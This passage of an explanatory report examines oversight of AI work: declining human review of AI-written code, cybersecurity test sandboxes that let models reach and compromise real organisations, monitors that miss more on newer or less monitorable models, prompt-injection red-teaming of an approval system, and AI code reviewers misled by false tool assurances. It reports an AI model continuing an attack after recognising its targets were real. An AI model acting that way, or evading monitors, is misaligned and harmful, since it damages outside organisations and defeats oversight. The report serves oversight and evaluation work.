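| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |

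The reviewers were not idle. If these percentages and the 3.1-fold growth cover about the same period, people reviewed 2.4 times as many changes as before. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold:

(32% × 3.1) ÷ 11% ≈ 9

The company's usual measures of quality barely moved. The share of changes merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. A manager could easily conclude that review had kept up.

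The merge rate is weak evidence because the reviewers decide it. If they approve changes without reading them, the rate stays high. Reverts are better evidence because they come after approval, but someone has to notice a fault before undoing it. In this invented example, 5 per cent of changes are faulty throughout, while both reviewers and users become less likely to spot a fault:

| | Before | After |
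|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Faulty changes | 50 | 150 |
| Faults caught in review | 25 | 30 |
| Faulty changes merged | 25 | 120 |
| Faults noticed later and reverted | 10 | 30 |
| Faults still in use | 15 | 90 |

Reverts equal 1 per cent of submitted changes in both periods, although six times as many faults remain in use.

Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. They could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with faults in new AI-written code. They also checked what developers submitted in the two weeks after an AI-written change, and found that a bug fix in the same set of code was no more likely than a new feature. That is mildly reassuring, but the check would miss a fix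 by a colleague or a fault that took a month to appear. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but that they cannot rule out slower damage.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect, had even less review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the merged changes people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Projects also approved AI-assisted changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little stake in the code than when they came from core members. A risk-based approach would instead recommend closer scrutiny of changes from people with little stake.

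*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably caused it. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by about half from early 2024, whether or not the code showed evidence of AI use. A company that audits only its AI-written changes could therefore miss a decline in how closely people review the rest.

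### Test environments that were not isolated

To test whether their models could carry out cyberattacks, AI companies have them attack invented companies on a closed network. They often switch off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure everything the model can do. Such a test is safe only if the model cannot reach anything outside that network.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached another company's systems. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the access.

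The test environment belonged to Irregular, an outside company that evaluates AI models. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about it until July.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident with the same cause, from January, that its first review had missed. The fault had therefore caused harm about six months before anyone found it. In its July account, Anthropic did not say when the connection was first open, who had last confirmed that it was closed, or whether anyone had tested it. If each company thought the other had checked, a named owner for the isolation might have prevented the misunderstanding.

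Anthropic lists several checks that could have helped, including validating every route to the internet before the tests, monitoring the logs during them, and reading the transcripts more thoroughly. Validating the routes would probably have been the most effective. A random sample of 300 transcripts would have had about a 99 per cent chance of missing all six runs. But a technician could have tried to open a harmless outside web page from inside the environment, and let the tests start only if the attempt failed. A made-up customer would have exposed the fault in Starling's sanctions screening in the same way.

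Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with the same supplier, Irregular. The OpenAI incident was separate from the one OpenAI disclosed in July. According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular's spokesperson said that Meta's incident arose from the same problem Anthropic had disclosed. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that OpenAI also blamed a misconfigured test environment, and that Irregular lists Google as a customer.

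When several large companies use the same supplier, each may assume somebody has checked it because the others use it. Neither that assumption nor a security certificate is a good substitute for testing the service they receive. Irregular said in August that there were no "current open issues", but its customers could confirm this only by trying the connection themselves.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day its review began. It promised to expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts, improve its tools for investigating them, and examine its suppliers more rigorously. Irregular said it was strengthening the security of its tests. Anthropic did not say in its July account how often anyone will retest the isolation, although a supplier can reopen a connection by accident after any update.

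### Re-testing monitors on each new model

Some monitors check an agent's actions, and others flag signs of danger in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In both cases, the miss rate depends partly on the model being watched, so a monitor validated on one model may perform worse on the next.

OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model's written reasoning was less monitorable than before, meaning it was a less useful guide to what the model was doing. If a monitor that reads such reasoning caught 90 of 100 planted dangerous runs by an old model but only 60 of 100 by a new one, its misses would rise from 10 to 40 even though nobody had changed the monitor.

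Models can also behave differently in the same situation. In Anthropic's three incidents, the oldest model continued its attack after its written reasoning identified the systems it had reached as real. The newest model stopped when it found similar evidence that its target was real. Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. They are still a good reason not to assume that one model's result applies to its successor.

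Tests are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before launch. If developers try a monitor only on exercises that are obviously tests, they might therefore never check it against the behaviour that occurs in real use.

The attacks used in a test can also be out of date. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to hide malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newer Claude models in auto mode. By the rule of three, this would put the true success rate below about 0.4 per cent. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and counting scenarios raises the limit to about 4 per cent. Trajectory Labs had also refined the attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks designed for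 the newer ones might succeed more often.

An improved tool still needs a full re-test. Anthropic strengthened auto mode against Apollo's attacks. On a fresh set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. A developer who re-tested only the attacks missed before would not have found the new misses.

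A company should therefore review a monitor's approval whenever it changes the monitor or the model being watched. It can test the monitor on dangerous and harmless runs by the new model and compare the rates of missed dangerous runs and false alarms with the old ones. A bank that does this has to set its own standard, because SR 26-2 excludes generative AI.

### AI reviewers that trust other tools

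A company short of reviewers can use a second AI model to check the first one's work, but models can over-trust tools too. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to judge whether pieces of code had a security flaw. The researchers also gave the models notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it.

Some notes were true. Liu and Gao invented the others, which were either false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing. They tested eleven model configurations on 916 pairs of code samples, each pair containing a flawed version and a repaired one.

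False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and often improved it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. The models were therefore more likely to accept a false clearance than a false alarm. People in the mammography study likewise missed more cancers when the software had left them unmarked.

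A checklist made one model worse at judging whether code was safe. In a preliminary test on 30 pairs, the model judged ten correctly without any notes. It judged only five or six correctly when it had to work through the analyser's points one by one, because it called more of the code safe after finishing the list.

Rewording the instructions did not reliably help either. The best version, which presented assurances as claims to verify, worked at first but failed on new cases. Adding a separate step worked better. The model checked each note against the code and was given the results before it reached a verdict. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points for one model, but the gain for a second was about half as large and not statistically significant.

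Liu and Gao tested short pieces of C and C++ code, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a complete program. Their results do suggest that anyone testing an AI reviewer should give it false assurances as well as false alarms, because a reviewer that disputes every false alarm could still accept an assurance without checking it.

In Anthropic's auto mode, the software that approves an agent's actions receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanation, so that the explanation can't lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic also included the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions, the software did worse on the test of actions that exceeded instructions.

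### When automated review makes sense

The main argument for automated review is that it can handle more changes than people can. The company that He and colleagues studied would have had to hire many more reviewers to check three times as many changes with the same care. Software also doesn't get tired. Auto mode's catch rate stayed the same however long a session lasted, while the testers' rate fell by more than two-thirds.

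False alarms can also do little harm. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones. The agent looks for another way to do the job, so a wrong block usually leads to just one more attempt, which is much less harmful than wrongly rejecting a job applicant.

But the comparison depends on what the software replaces. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, and arguably a step back for those who had reviewed every action carefully. A company can find out how carefully its staff review actions by planting dangerous requests among those they review before it makes the change. If staff catch only one in seven, as the testers did, the company would lose little by automating routine approvals.

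People are still useful where they have evidence that the software lacks. An engineer may know that a database described as a test copy contains real customer records. She can't check 500 commands a day against what she knows, but she could check the few that delete data or send it outside the company.

### Embedded outside evaluators

Much of this evidence comes from companies testing their own products. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment.

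These pledges don't show whether any evaluator has started work, what evaluators may see, or whether they can publish without the company's consent. In July, Anthropic was discussing a narrower arrangement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR would review the three incidents with access to all the transcripts and some access to the models. In a later post, Anthropic still described the review as planned.

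An outside evaluator is not automatically reliable, since Irregular was one and the fault was in its own test environment. An evaluator whose contract the company can end also has a reason to avoid reporting bad news, much as a testing firm may not want to lose a large customer. Someone inside the company, however, can see logs and settings that an outsider would have to request, and may hear from staff about problems that never reach a published report.

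An embedded evaluator would be most useful if she could run the tests herself. She could choose the seeded errors without telling the team that built the monitor, try to reach the internet from inside a test environment, and ask who had last confirmed that the connection was closed. She would also need the power to delay a launch, or direct access to someone who has it. At TD Bank, auditors and consultants reported weaknesses for years, but managers left them unresolved.
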